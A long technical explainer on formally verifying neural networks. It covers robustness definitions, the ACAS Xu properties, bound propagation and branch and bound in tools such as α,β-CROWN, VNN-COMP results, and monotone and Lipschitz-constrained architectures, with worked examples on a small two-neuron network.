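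The versions of robustness also differ in whether they can sensibly be required around every input instead of only chosen ones. A classifier has to switch labels somewhere, so classification robustness cannot sensibly hold around every point. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) observes that this would require a strip of width ε, in which both labels are acceptable, between any two classes, and that ordinary training does not produce such strips. Lipschitz robustness can reasonably be required around every point, and is then equivalent to ordinary Lipschitz continuity with constant L. Around a single point it is much weaker, because it compares other inputs only with the centre. For example, the same paper gives the function that returns x for rational x and 0 for irrational x, which satisfies Lipschitz robustness around 0 with L = 1 but is discontinuous at every other point.

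Casadio and colleagues also found that how often a network counts as robust depends heavily on the definition used. They trained networks with 30 hidden neurons on pictures of clothing and of traffic signs, then checked 200 test images from each set with Marabou, using ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. After ordinary training, the clothing network satisfied classification robustness for 1.5% of the images and standard robustness for 0.5%. After training for Lipschitz robustness, the figures were 34% and 100%. Neither network satisfied Lipschitz robustness for any image, even when trained for it. The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because standard robustness allowed the output to move by 10, while Lipschitz robustness with these settings would keep it within 1 of its original value.

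Names can also be misleading. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks a property with a parameter called "Lipschitz" around each training point. According to the paper, this property is effectively standard robustness, so a network can satisfy it and still violate Lipschitz robustness.

Users often encode classification robustness for a verifier by appending a linear layer to the network, as *No Soundness in the Real World* describes. The layer computes f(x)_y − f(x)_i for every class i other than the expected class y, and the property is that all these differences are positive. The input set need not be a ball; *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) defines a robustness property as a pair (I, K), where I is any region of inputs and K is the class the network must assign to every input in I.

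A known Lipschitz constant can sometimes replace the verifier. If every difference f(x)_y − f(x)_i changes by at most L times the distance the input moves, and the smallest difference at x̂ is m, then every input closer than m/L to x̂ gets the same label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls this certification, as opposed to verification. In certification, the classifier comes with a program that returns a safe radius for each input, without running an external algorithm to check it.

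### ACAS Xu and a property that is not about robustness

Robustness is a popular property to verify partly because nobody can define exactly which images show a shirt. When a network's inputs are physical quantities, engineers can describe dangerous situations directly. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions.

Its benchmark has 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right.

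Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. The one they called φ1 is the specification that Albarghouthi borrows as an example. In full it reads:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691 feet, v_own ≥ 1,145 feet per second and v_int ≤ 60 feet per second,
then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500

φ1 has no reference input and does not compare two outputs. It covers a large region in which both angles vary freely, and a network could satisfy it while reacting violently to tiny changes of angle. It also promises less than a pilot might assume. Since the lowest score wins, a cap on the score for "clear of conflict" does not ensure that the system issues this advisory, because a turn could score lower still. φ3 constrains the advisory itself: if the intruder is nearby, straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

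The first four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives 4·45 + 6 = 186 questions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In VNN-COMP 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per question, three tools answered all 186. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the networks violate some of the properties their designers wanted. The benchmark also appears in commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* presents the check as one step in a series on verifying and deploying the networks.

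### Bounding the output of network B

Two ways of proving such a property are easy to follow by hand on network B:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(3·x1 + x2 − 2)
output = h1 − h2

Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let the property be that the output is at most 1.5.

Interval bound propagation computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. The sum x1 + 2·x2 − 1 is smallest when both inputs are 0 and largest when both are 1, so it lies in [−1, 2]. ReLU turns this into [0, 2]. In the same way, 3·x1 + x2 − 2 lies in [−2, 2], and h2 lies in [0, 2]. The output is largest when h1 is as large and h2 as small as possible, and smallest in the opposite case:

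0 − 2 ≤ h1 − h2 ≤ 2 − 0

The resulting range [−2, 2] is guaranteed to contain every output, but it does not prove the property, because 2 is greater than 1.5. It does not refute the property either, because the range also includes values the network cannot output. An output of 2 would need h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, but the only input with h1 = 2 is (1, 1), where h2 is also 2. The range is too wide because the method does not account for both neurons receiving the same inputs.

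An exact answer comes from splitting on whether each ReLU is active (its sum is positive) or inactive (it returns 0). Within each combination the network is an ordinary linear function on a polygon, so its extreme values lie at corners:

both inactive: the output is 0
only h1 active: the output is x1 + 2·x2 − 1, which ranges from 0 to 4/3
only h2 active: the output is 2 − 3·x1 − x2, which ranges from −1 to 0
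both active: the output is 1 − 2·x1 + x2, which ranges from −1 to 4/3

The exact range is therefore [−1, 4/3]. The network reaches 4/3 at (1/3, 1) and −1 at (1, 0). Since 4/3 is below 1.5, the property holds.

Interval propagation takes little more computation than running the network, while n neurons can produce up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive states. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which makes checking every combination infeasible, and the verification problem is NP-complete in general. In practice, many neurons are stable, meaning that they are always active or always inactive on the inputs in question, so the verifier only needs to split on the unstable ones.

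The number of unstable neurons depends on how the network is written, not only on the function it computes. If a sum z is always positive, a single stable neuron can pass it on. But z also equals t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) for any number t, and both of these neurons are unstable if t lies inside the range of z. The Relusplitter benchmark in VNN-COMP uses this kind of rewriting to produce networks that compute the same function as the originals but are harder to verify.

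### Linear relaxation

Current verifiers start with an approach between the two methods, bounding each neuron above and below by linear functions of the inputs instead of by a fixed range. CROWN, published in 2018, is the best-known version.

Suppose interval propagation has shown that a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then h = ReLU(z) satisfies

h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)
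h ≥ α·z, for any α between 0 and 1

The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The lower bound is a line through the origin that stays below the graph, and the verifier can choose its slope.

An upper bound on the output of network B needs an upper bound on h1 and a lower bound on h2. With l = −1 and u = 2, the first is

h1 ≤ 2·(x1 + 2·x2)/3

and the second is h2 ≥ α·(3·x1 + x2 − 2). Subtracting gives

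output ≤ (2/3 − 3α)·x1 + (4/3 − α)·x2 + 2α

Because x1 and x2 still appear in the formula, contributions from the two neurons can now cancel. The largest value of the right-hand side on the square depends on α. It is 2 with α = 0, no better than interval propagation, and 7/3 with α = 1, which is worse. The best choice, α = 2/9, gives 14/9, or about 1.56, which is clearly better than 2 but still narrowly fails to prove the property.

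In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the output and replaces each layer's neurons with their linear bounds in terms of the previous layer, until only the inputs remain. Each unstable neuron has its own slope. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for these slopes, which the tool adjusts by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so a poor adjustment may waste time but can't make the bound invalid.

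### Branch and bound

If the bound does not prove the property, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into two subproblems and computes a new bound for each. It then discards every subproblem whose bound proves the property and splits the rest.

On network B, a single split on h1 is enough. If h1 is inactive, the output is −h2, which is at most 0. If h1 is active, it equals x1 + 2·x2 − 1 and needs no relaxation:

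output ≤ (1 − 3α)·x1 + (2 − α)·x2 − 1 + 2α

With α = 1/3, the largest value on the square is 4/3. Both branches are below 1.5, so the verifier has proved the property with two cases instead of four.

Splitting on h2 goes less well. In the branch where h2 is inactive, the output equals h1, and the upper bound on h1 is again 2 at the point (1, 1). That point does not belong to the branch, because h2 is active there. To use this fact, the verifier adds a multiple of the branch's own condition, 3·x1 + x2 ≤ 2, to the bound:

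output ≤ 2·(x1 + 2·x2)/3 + β·(2 − 3·x1 − x2), with β ≥ 0

The added term is never negative inside the branch, so the bound remains valid there. At (1, 1) the term is negative, which lowers the bound. The best value, β = 2/9, gives 14/9, the same bound the verifier had before splitting. The branch with h2 active also gives 14/9. The verifier still has to split on h1 or recompute the range of h1's sum within each branch. On a large network, a run of such unhelpful splits can use up the whole time limit, which is why much research goes into choosing the right neuron to split. The multipliers β are the β in the name α,β-CROWN.

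A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. If it cuts the square at x1 = 1/2, interval propagation alone gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the left half. The right half needs three more cuts, which leaves five boxes, each with an upper bound of at most 1.5. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, as in ACAS Xu, but badly for images with thousands of pixels.

Splitting inputs also may never finish. Suppose the property were that the output is at most 4/3, which is true. Repeated halving never places a boundary at x1 = 1/3, so some box always contains the point (1/3, 1) and extends past x1 = 1/3 on both sides. Interval propagation gives that box a bound slightly above 4/3, however small the box is. Splitting on neurons ends after finitely many cases, so it can give a complete verifier.

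### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built in 2017, gave each neuron two variables, one for the sum and one for the result of ReLU. It used the simplex method to solve the linear constraints as if the two were unrelated, then repaired pairs that violated the ReLU condition. It split a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when repeated repairs had failed. Reluplex settled many of the ACAS Xu questions, on networks far larger than earlier exact methods could handle. Its successor, Marabou, appeared in 2019 and is still used in research on specifications, including the robustness and drone studies above. In 2021, Casadio and colleagues shrank their hidden layer from 100 neurons to 30 so that Marabou could handle the network. Marabou is not among the ranked tools in VNN-COMP 2025 or 2026.

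α,β-CROWN won both years. According to the description that its developers supplied to Ladner and colleagues, it computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, which can handle many branches at once, and incorporates the split conditions into them. It adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations. For smaller networks, it can also hand the problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, which handles variables restricted to whole numbers and can therefore represent "active" and "inactive" as 1 and 0. Extensions cover functions other than ReLU, including those in transformers.

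Other tools keep the loop of bounding and splitting but change parts of it. PyRAT and CORA enclose the possible values in zonotopes, symmetric shapes that can be slanted in any direction to capture some of the dependence between neurons. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from SMT solvers, to record combinations of active and inactive neurons that it has already ruled out.

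Many tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. A common method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted set. SuperSimple, a baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, runs such a search but does not use branch and bound. If the search finds nothing, it tries to prove the property using CROWN with fixed and with optimised slopes, and stops if these fail. On ACAS Xu in 2026, it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. Most violations in ACAS Xu are easy to find, and most of the work of branch and bound goes into proving that none exists.

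### Writing a query in VNN-LIB

The tools can compete because they read the same questions. A query in VNN-LIB 2.0 states its version, declares one or more networks, and then lists assertions. For the property that network B's output is at most 1.5, the declarations and assertions are:

```
(declare-network B
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
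(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so X[0] is x1. The last line describes a violation, so the right answer is "unsatisfiable". For classification robustness, the last assertion would be an "or" that lists every way another class could score at least as high as class y.

The solver chooses only the inputs, and the user's network file determines all other values. Assertions can use "and", "or", comparisons and arithmetic, but not quantifiers. The only quantifier is an implicit "there is an input" in front of the whole query, so users cannot write "for every network".

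Version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether the output of a taxiing aircraft's controller stays close to a linear formula in its inputs. Version 1.0 could not express this comparison between output and inputs, so Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. Other users merged several networks into one file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that the tool then verifies a different file from the one people deploy.

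Version 2.0 lets a query name several networks, or several copies of one. The following lines, added after the declaration of B, ask whether B fails to be monotone:

```
(declare-network B2 (equal-to B)
  (declare-input  X2 real [2])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] X2[0]))
(assert (<= X[1] X2[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] Y2[0]))
```

The pair of inputs that showed this earlier, X = (0, 1) and X2 = (1, 1), is one solution. The keyword "equal-to" means that both names refer to the same model file, so the solver can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. With "isomorphic-to", the two networks have the same graph but may have different weights, as when an engineer compares a network before and after retraining. A declaration can also name the values inside a hidden layer so that assertions can constrain them.

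Every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version 2.0 query. The extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted for, included four that exist only in version 2.0. One concerns monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, and another compares pairs of these networks.

### What the tools can settle

The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 92%, ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years. PyRAT settled 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

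These shares depend heavily on the choice of questions. Almost a third of them, 1,080, concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN had settled all 1,080 questions in that benchmark the year before. Individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
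| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but only five numbers vary, and the tool settled all but one of the questions. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but in some of its 18 questions only one pixel can change. The transformers are all small. The two in the vision transformer benchmark have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they label about 60% of their test images correctly.

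The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN can verify, so the 80% figure understates how often α,β-CROWN would succeed on a random image. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 questions on this benchmark.

For a new benchmark in 2026, Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The networks had been trained in a way that makes robustness easier to prove. The tool ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 runs, and on 14% of the runs for the worst network. Time limits were not the main obstacle to proving robustness. One network labelled 83.5% of its images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66% that the label stayed correct under changes of up to 2/255. For a similar network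 and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

The 2026 results list one incorrect answer for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 955 for a newcomer called Agate. These counts do not measure unsoundness, because they also include missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's author blames a last-minute bug that spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out. Vibecheck and PyRAT had no incorrect answers. SobolBox is unsound by design, because it samples inputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation near the most extreme outputs.

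In the 2025 competition, the number of answers counted as incorrect depended heavily on the scoring rule. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice after finding that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. When a counterexample had to violate the property exactly on the organisers' machine, the tools had 62 incorrect answers in total. With a tolerance of one millionth, they had 495, of which 437 came from SobolBox. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 properties as proved and α,β-CROWN reported 29 as violated, so the two contradicted each other on at least 19 properties. Neither tool lost points on that benchmark under the exact rule, but with the tolerance NNV had 19 incorrect answers.

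A false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample, so having no known false proofs is weak evidence that a tool is sound. Two benchmarks are designed to catch unsound tools. One encodes 100 random logical formulas as networks, half of them satisfiable and half not, so the organisers know every answer in advance. The other, SoundnessBench, contains networks with planted counterexamples that gradient-based searches tend to miss. The organisers eventually want to require every tool that reports a property as proved to supply a proof that others can check.

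## Properties that can be built in or checked after training

A verifier that finds a violation gives the user a counterexample, but the user still needs a better network. For some properties, engineers can instead train a type of network for which a structural theorem already guarantees the property. They can build in monotonicity, a small Lipschitz constant or a limit on the outputs, or check for it after training. Building a property in restricts what the network can learn, while checking it afterwards can take too long or cover too few inputs.

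### Monotonicity as a two-copy property

The induction in the section on structural properties shows that a network with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions is monotone. If a trained network has some negative weights, a solver can look for a counterexample, a pair of inputs x ≤ x' with F(x) > F(x'). A single run of the network cannot reveal a violation, because monotonicity is a relation between two outputs.

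The standard solution is self-composition, which *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) adopts from program verification. Two copies of F side by side form one larger network that maps (x, x') to (F(x), F(x')). Monotonicity of F is then an ordinary reachability property of the larger network, with precondition x ≤ x' and postcondition F(x) ≤ F(x'). The query language of Roy and colleagues supports such copies directly.

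The second copy makes the problem much harder. Two copies of a network with n neurons can have up to 4^n combinations of active and inactive states, instead of 2^n for one copy. For network B, that is up to 16 combinations instead of four.

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, timed two searches for monotonicity violations in a network that predicts a car's fuel economy. Their solver took 48 minutes to find the pair of inputs with the largest violation for one feature. A similar search with one of the two inputs fixed took a few seconds.

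Sivaraman and colleagues used the faster search to repair predictions. For an input x, the solver finds the largest output of F on any input x' ≤ x, and the system returns that value instead of F(x). They call this function the upper envelope. It is monotone for any F, because raising x only adds inputs to the set the solver searches. On the unit square, network B's output falls from 1 at (0, 1) to 0 at (1, 1). The upper envelope is 1 at (0, 1) and 4/3 at (1, 1), since B reaches 4/3 at (1/3, 1).

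The envelope had little effect on accuracy. On the fuel data, the mean squared error went from 9.33 to between 9.19 and 9.63, depending on which features had to be monotone, even though up to half of the cars had a counterexample before the repair. But each prediction requires a call to the solver, and the calls become slower as the network grows.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, avoided the second copy by checking slopes. A ReLU network is monotone exactly when none of its linear pieces has a negative slope in any input. Let z1 and z2 be 1 if the corresponding hidden neuron of network B is active and 0 otherwise. The slopes of B are

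in x1: z1 − 3·z2
in x2: 2·z1 − z2

A mixed-integer programming solver searches for the input with the smallest slope. For network B, it would find a slope of −3, for instance at (0.9, 0), where only h2 is active. Network A has plus signs in place of both minus signs, so its slope is never negative.

This check took less than four seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, on a computer with 48 cores. The method becomes impractical with around a thousand integer variables, so Liu, Han and colleagues divided deeper networks into blocks of two layers and checked each block separately. The whole network is monotone if every block is, though a monotone network can also contain blocks that aren't. They trained each block to be monotone, and increased the penalty on negative slopes tenfold whenever the check failed.

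The theorem about non-negative weights would not have covered the networks that passed. In one of them, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from the monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights.

### What non-negative weights cost

A ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases along any straight line. This follows by another induction on layers, since a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is the ReLU of a convex function.

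A convex function cannot rise and then level off. Suppose a convex network approximates the score min(x, 1) for x between 0 and 2, with an error of at most e. Its value at 1 is at least 1 − e. Because the network is convex, this value is also at most the average of its values at 0 and 2, which is at most (e + 1 + e)/2. Hence 1 − e ≤ 1/2 + e, so e is at least 1/4, however many neurons or layers the network has.

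The older remedy was to use bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. These networks can approximate any monotone function on a bounded region, but they are harder to train and always level off eventually, even if the data keep rising. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) proves that ReLU suffices if layers alternate between ReLU and its mirror image, −ReLU(−x). Four layers can then approximate any monotone function.

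Negative weights can have the same effect. The function min(x, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which has two weights of −1 that together preserve the direction of change. A four-layer ReLU network whose weights are all zero or negative can therefore approximate every monotone function, although one whose weights are all zero or positive cannot.

Sartor and colleagues also designed a layer that needs no restriction on its weights. It splits the weight matrix W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻, and computes

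W⁺·ReLU(x) + W⁻·ReLU(−x) + b

If x rises, ReLU(x) cannot fall and ReLU(−x) cannot rise. Since W⁻ has no positive entries, neither product can fall. The layer is therefore monotone for all values of W, and training cannot break this, just as it cannot break causal masking in a transformer. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, achieved the same guarantee for networks that learn a curve on each connection instead of a single weight. An earlier monotone version of these networks enforced the constraint only on some parameter values and had to correct the parameters during training.

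On standard data sets, the accuracy cost of building monotonicity in has largely disappeared. In 2020, Liu, Han and colleagues reported 68.8% accuracy for their certified networks in predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and 67.3% for networks with non-negative weights. Sartor and colleagues compared the certified networks with newer results:

| Task | Trained freely, then certified | Non-negative weights, sigmoid | Layer with W⁺ and W⁻ |
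|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (accuracy) | 68.8% | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Loan default (accuracy) | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Blog comments (error, lower is better) | 0.159 | 0.154 | 0.149 |

The differences are small, and the tasks are fairly undemanding because only a minority of the features have to be monotone (4 of 13 for predicting reoffending). Still, there is no sign here that training without the monotonicity constraint and certifying afterwards gives better predictions.

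### Exact ranges from two evaluations

Monotonicity also makes other properties easy to check. On a box, a monotone function is smallest at the corner where every input is lowest and largest at the opposite corner. Network A returns 0 at (0, 0) and 4 at (1, 1), so its exact range on the unit square is 0 to 4. Two evaluations are enough to check any upper or lower bound on the output over that box, however many neurons the network has. An ε-ball in the maximum norm is also a box, so standard robustness of a single output is just as easy to check.

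Classification is harder because it compares scores, and the difference between two monotone scores need not be monotone. In Network B, for example, the neurons h1 and h2 are both monotone, but the output h1 − h2 is not.

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build networks that always have this form. Let P and N be two monotone networks, and let the output be P − N. On a box with lowest corner l and highest corner u,

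P(l) − N(u) ≤ output ≤ P(u) − N(l)

For network B on the unit square, this gives the range −2 to 2, the same as interval bound propagation. Fingerhut and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods always agree on such networks, although their method was about ten times faster in their tests.

The width of the range depends on how the function is split into P and N. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width is at least the total amount the output rises and falls along any path on which no input decreases. Network B's output rises by 4/3 from (0, 0) to (1/3, 1) and falls by 4/3 from there to (1, 1), for a total of 8/3. No such path in the square has a larger total, and the best split gives a range of exactly this width, from −4/3 to 4/3. This is enough to prove that B's output is at most 1.5. B's true range is −1 to 4/3.

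The width is a simple function of the weights, so it can be added to the training loss as a penalty to help find a good split. On a function of one input, an eight-layer network of this kind produced ranges about 5% wider than the outputs that Fingerhut and colleagues sampled. On the same networks, CROWN's ranges were 26% wider, and those of α-CROWN, the version with adjustable slopes, were 0.2% wider. The new method took 0.2 milliseconds, CROWN took 54 and α-CROWN took 4,330.

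The architecture's R² score, which is 1 for perfect predictions, was at most 0.011 lower than that of an unrestricted network, but too large a penalty reduced the score on one task from 0.9999 to 0.86. The method also works poorly on shallow networks. With two layers, the range it computed was almost six times as wide as the range of sampled outputs, while zonotopes on an unrestricted network gave a range within 8% of the sampled width. All of these tests used small regression problems, so they don't show how well the method would work for image classifiers.

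The same use of corners can prove that a system stays safe over time. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that is low on all starting states, high on all unsafe ones, and cannot go from low to high in one step. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) consider systems in which a higher state always leads to a higher next state, and any state above an unsafe one is also unsafe. Congestion on a road network is one example. They prove that every safe system of this kind has a monotone certificate, and they search for one using a neural network architecture that can approximate any monotone function.

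Alavi and colleagues divide the states into boxes. If the certificate is still low after one step from a box's highest corner, the same holds for every state in the box, so one simulator run can cover the whole box. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables, where competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. Their method assumes that the system itself is monotone, usually on the basis of physical knowledge. The simulator queries do not prove this, and the certificate may be worthless if the assumption is wrong.

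### The Lipschitz product bound

Every ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant, and a short induction gives an upper bound on it. Write ‖W‖ for the largest factor by which a matrix W can stretch a vector. In the maximum norm, this is the largest row sum of the absolute values of the entries. In the Euclidean norm, it is the largest singular value. The theorem is that a ReLU network with weight matrices W_1, …, W_l satisfies

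‖F(x) − F(x')‖ ≤ ‖W_l‖ · … · ‖W_1‖ · ‖x − x'‖

A network with no layers returns its input, so the claim holds with a factor of 1. Suppose it holds for k layers, and let u and u' be their outputs for x and x'. The bias cancels, so the next layer's weighted sums differ by W·(u − u'), whose norm is at most ‖W‖·‖u − u'‖. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it cannot increase this norm, and the claim holds for k + 1 layers. The same argument covers a last layer without ReLU.

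Unlike the monotonicity theorem, this one applies to all weights, so the bound holds however the network is trained, although training can change its size.

The bound is often far too large. In network B, the rows of the first matrix are (1, 2) and (3, 1), so its norm is 4. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the second norm is 2, and the product is 8. The true constant is the largest sum of absolute slopes on any linear piece:

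only h1 active: 1 + 2 = 3
only h2 active: 3 + 1 = 4
both active: 2 + 1 = 3

It is therefore 4, half the product bound. If no input moves by more than 1, the output could change by 8 only if the two hidden neurons each changed by 4, in opposite directions. But h1 can change by at most 3, and when both neurons are active, their largest changes have the same sign and partly cancel in the output.

At the point (0.2, 0.9), network B returns 1, because h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. The product bound guarantees that the output stays positive if each input moves by less than 1/8. The true Lipschitz constant would raise this radius to 1/4. The exact radius is 1/3, since lowering both inputs by 1/3 is the smallest change that brings the output to 0 (here the inputs may leave the unit square). A complete verifier could approximate the exact radius by repeated halving, as *Lipschitz Thinking* describes, but each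 step is a new verification problem, whereas the Lipschitz certificate requires only the output and one division.

If a classifier's two highest scores differ by a margin m, its safe radius is m/L, where L bounds the Lipschitz constant of every difference between scores. If L is instead the Lipschitz constant of the scores, the radius in the maximum norm is m/(2L), because the highest score can fall by L times the distance while another score rises by the same amount. In the Euclidean norm, the radius is m/(√2 L). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, gives a radius based on the same margin for general norms. Such a certificate shows that the label is stable but not that it is correct, so a network that misclassifies an input by a large margin can still have a large radius there.

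### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

To get useful certificates, designers make every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two inputs, so the product bound is 1. Rescaling a trained network does not increase the certified radius. Dividing network B's output by 8 reduces the product bound to 1, but it also reduces the output at (0.2, 0.9) to 1/8, so the radius is still 0.125. Training has to produce large margins while keeping the Lipschitz constant small.

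Orthogonal matrices are the natural choice of weights because they preserve Euclidean lengths exactly. A sequence of them does too, so multiplying the layers' constants loosens the overall bound only a little. However, keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters. They often failed to fit even modest data sets such as CIFAR-100 and did much worse on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

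In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters. Their training method moves from one orthogonal matrix to another using an approximation that takes little compute, and removes the accumulated errors after each pass through the data. They also had to replace ordinary convolutions. They proved that a filter sliding over a single-channel image, with the edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image, so their network shifts some of its channels by one position and mixes them with the orthogonal matrices.

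The usual measure is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Hu and colleagues report the best results so far for Lipschitz-based methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, they improve on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at a Euclidean radius of 1. Accuracy kept rising as the networks grew, whereas gains had levelled off quickly in earlier work.

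A Euclidean radius of 1 is difficult to compare with the ε-balls that most verifiers use. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius allows a single value to change across that whole range. But if all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image change equally, each can change by only about 0.0026, less than one step on the usual 255-step scale.

The product bound does not apply to most transformers. In standard attention, the inputs determine both the weights of the average and the values being averaged, so the output can change faster and faster as the inputs grow, and no single constant bounds its rate of change for all inputs. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) excludes attention-based networks for this reason and certifies a convolutional network that assigns a label to every pixel. Hu and colleagues also avoid attention and use shifts instead.

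The guarantee also depends on computing the norms correctly. If rounding errors leave the true norm slightly above a supposed bound of 1, the certified radius is slightly too large. Some researchers have therefore written certifiers and checked their correctness with a theorem prover.

### Checking global robustness with two copies

The corresponding check on an ordinary network is global robustness. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for a box of inputs Ω and one output F_i:

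for all x and x' in Ω, if |x − x'| ≤ ε, then |F_i(x) − F_i(x')| ≤ δ

The distance is again the largest change in any entry. A network with Lipschitz constant L satisfies this property on any box with δ = L·ε. Local robustness fixes one of the two inputs in advance, but here both vary, so the check needs two copies of the network.

Bounding the two copies separately gives only a loose limit on how much their outputs can differ. On the unit square, network B's outputs lie between −1 and 4/3, so these bounds allow a difference of 7/3 even when the inputs are almost identical. Verifiers therefore also track the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the other copy. If no input differs by more than ε, the sums for h1 differ by at most 3ε and those for h2 by at most 4ε. ReLU cannot increase these differences, so the outputs differ by at most 7ε. This is slightly better than the 8ε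 from the product bound, but the true limit is 4ε.

To improve such bounds, Fukuda and colleagues use branch and bound on the differences. Their tool, SABRE, splits a problem according to which copy has the larger sum at a neuron. On 230 questions about ACAS Xu, this settled 67 that simple bounds could not, while two methods that split individual neurons settled 12 and 9. Splitting individual neurons worked better on networks for CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. SABRE is also incomplete, since knowing which copy has the larger sum does not determine whether the neuron is active in either copy.

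Global robustness is much harder to settle than the local properties in VNN-COMP. Simple bounds settled 115 of the 817 questions and SABRE settled another 204, leaving 61% open. On ACAS Xu, the two together settled 109 of 230 questions with a limit of seven minutes each. The best tools in VNN-COMP settled every question about single runs of these networks. This is only a rough comparison because the properties and tools differ.

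The scope of "global" also depends on Ω. For ACAS Xu, Ω is the whole operating range of the system. For the image networks, it is a box around one image in which no pixel value may change by more than 12/256. The property then applies to all pairs of inputs in that small box, which is more than local robustness requires but far from covering all images.

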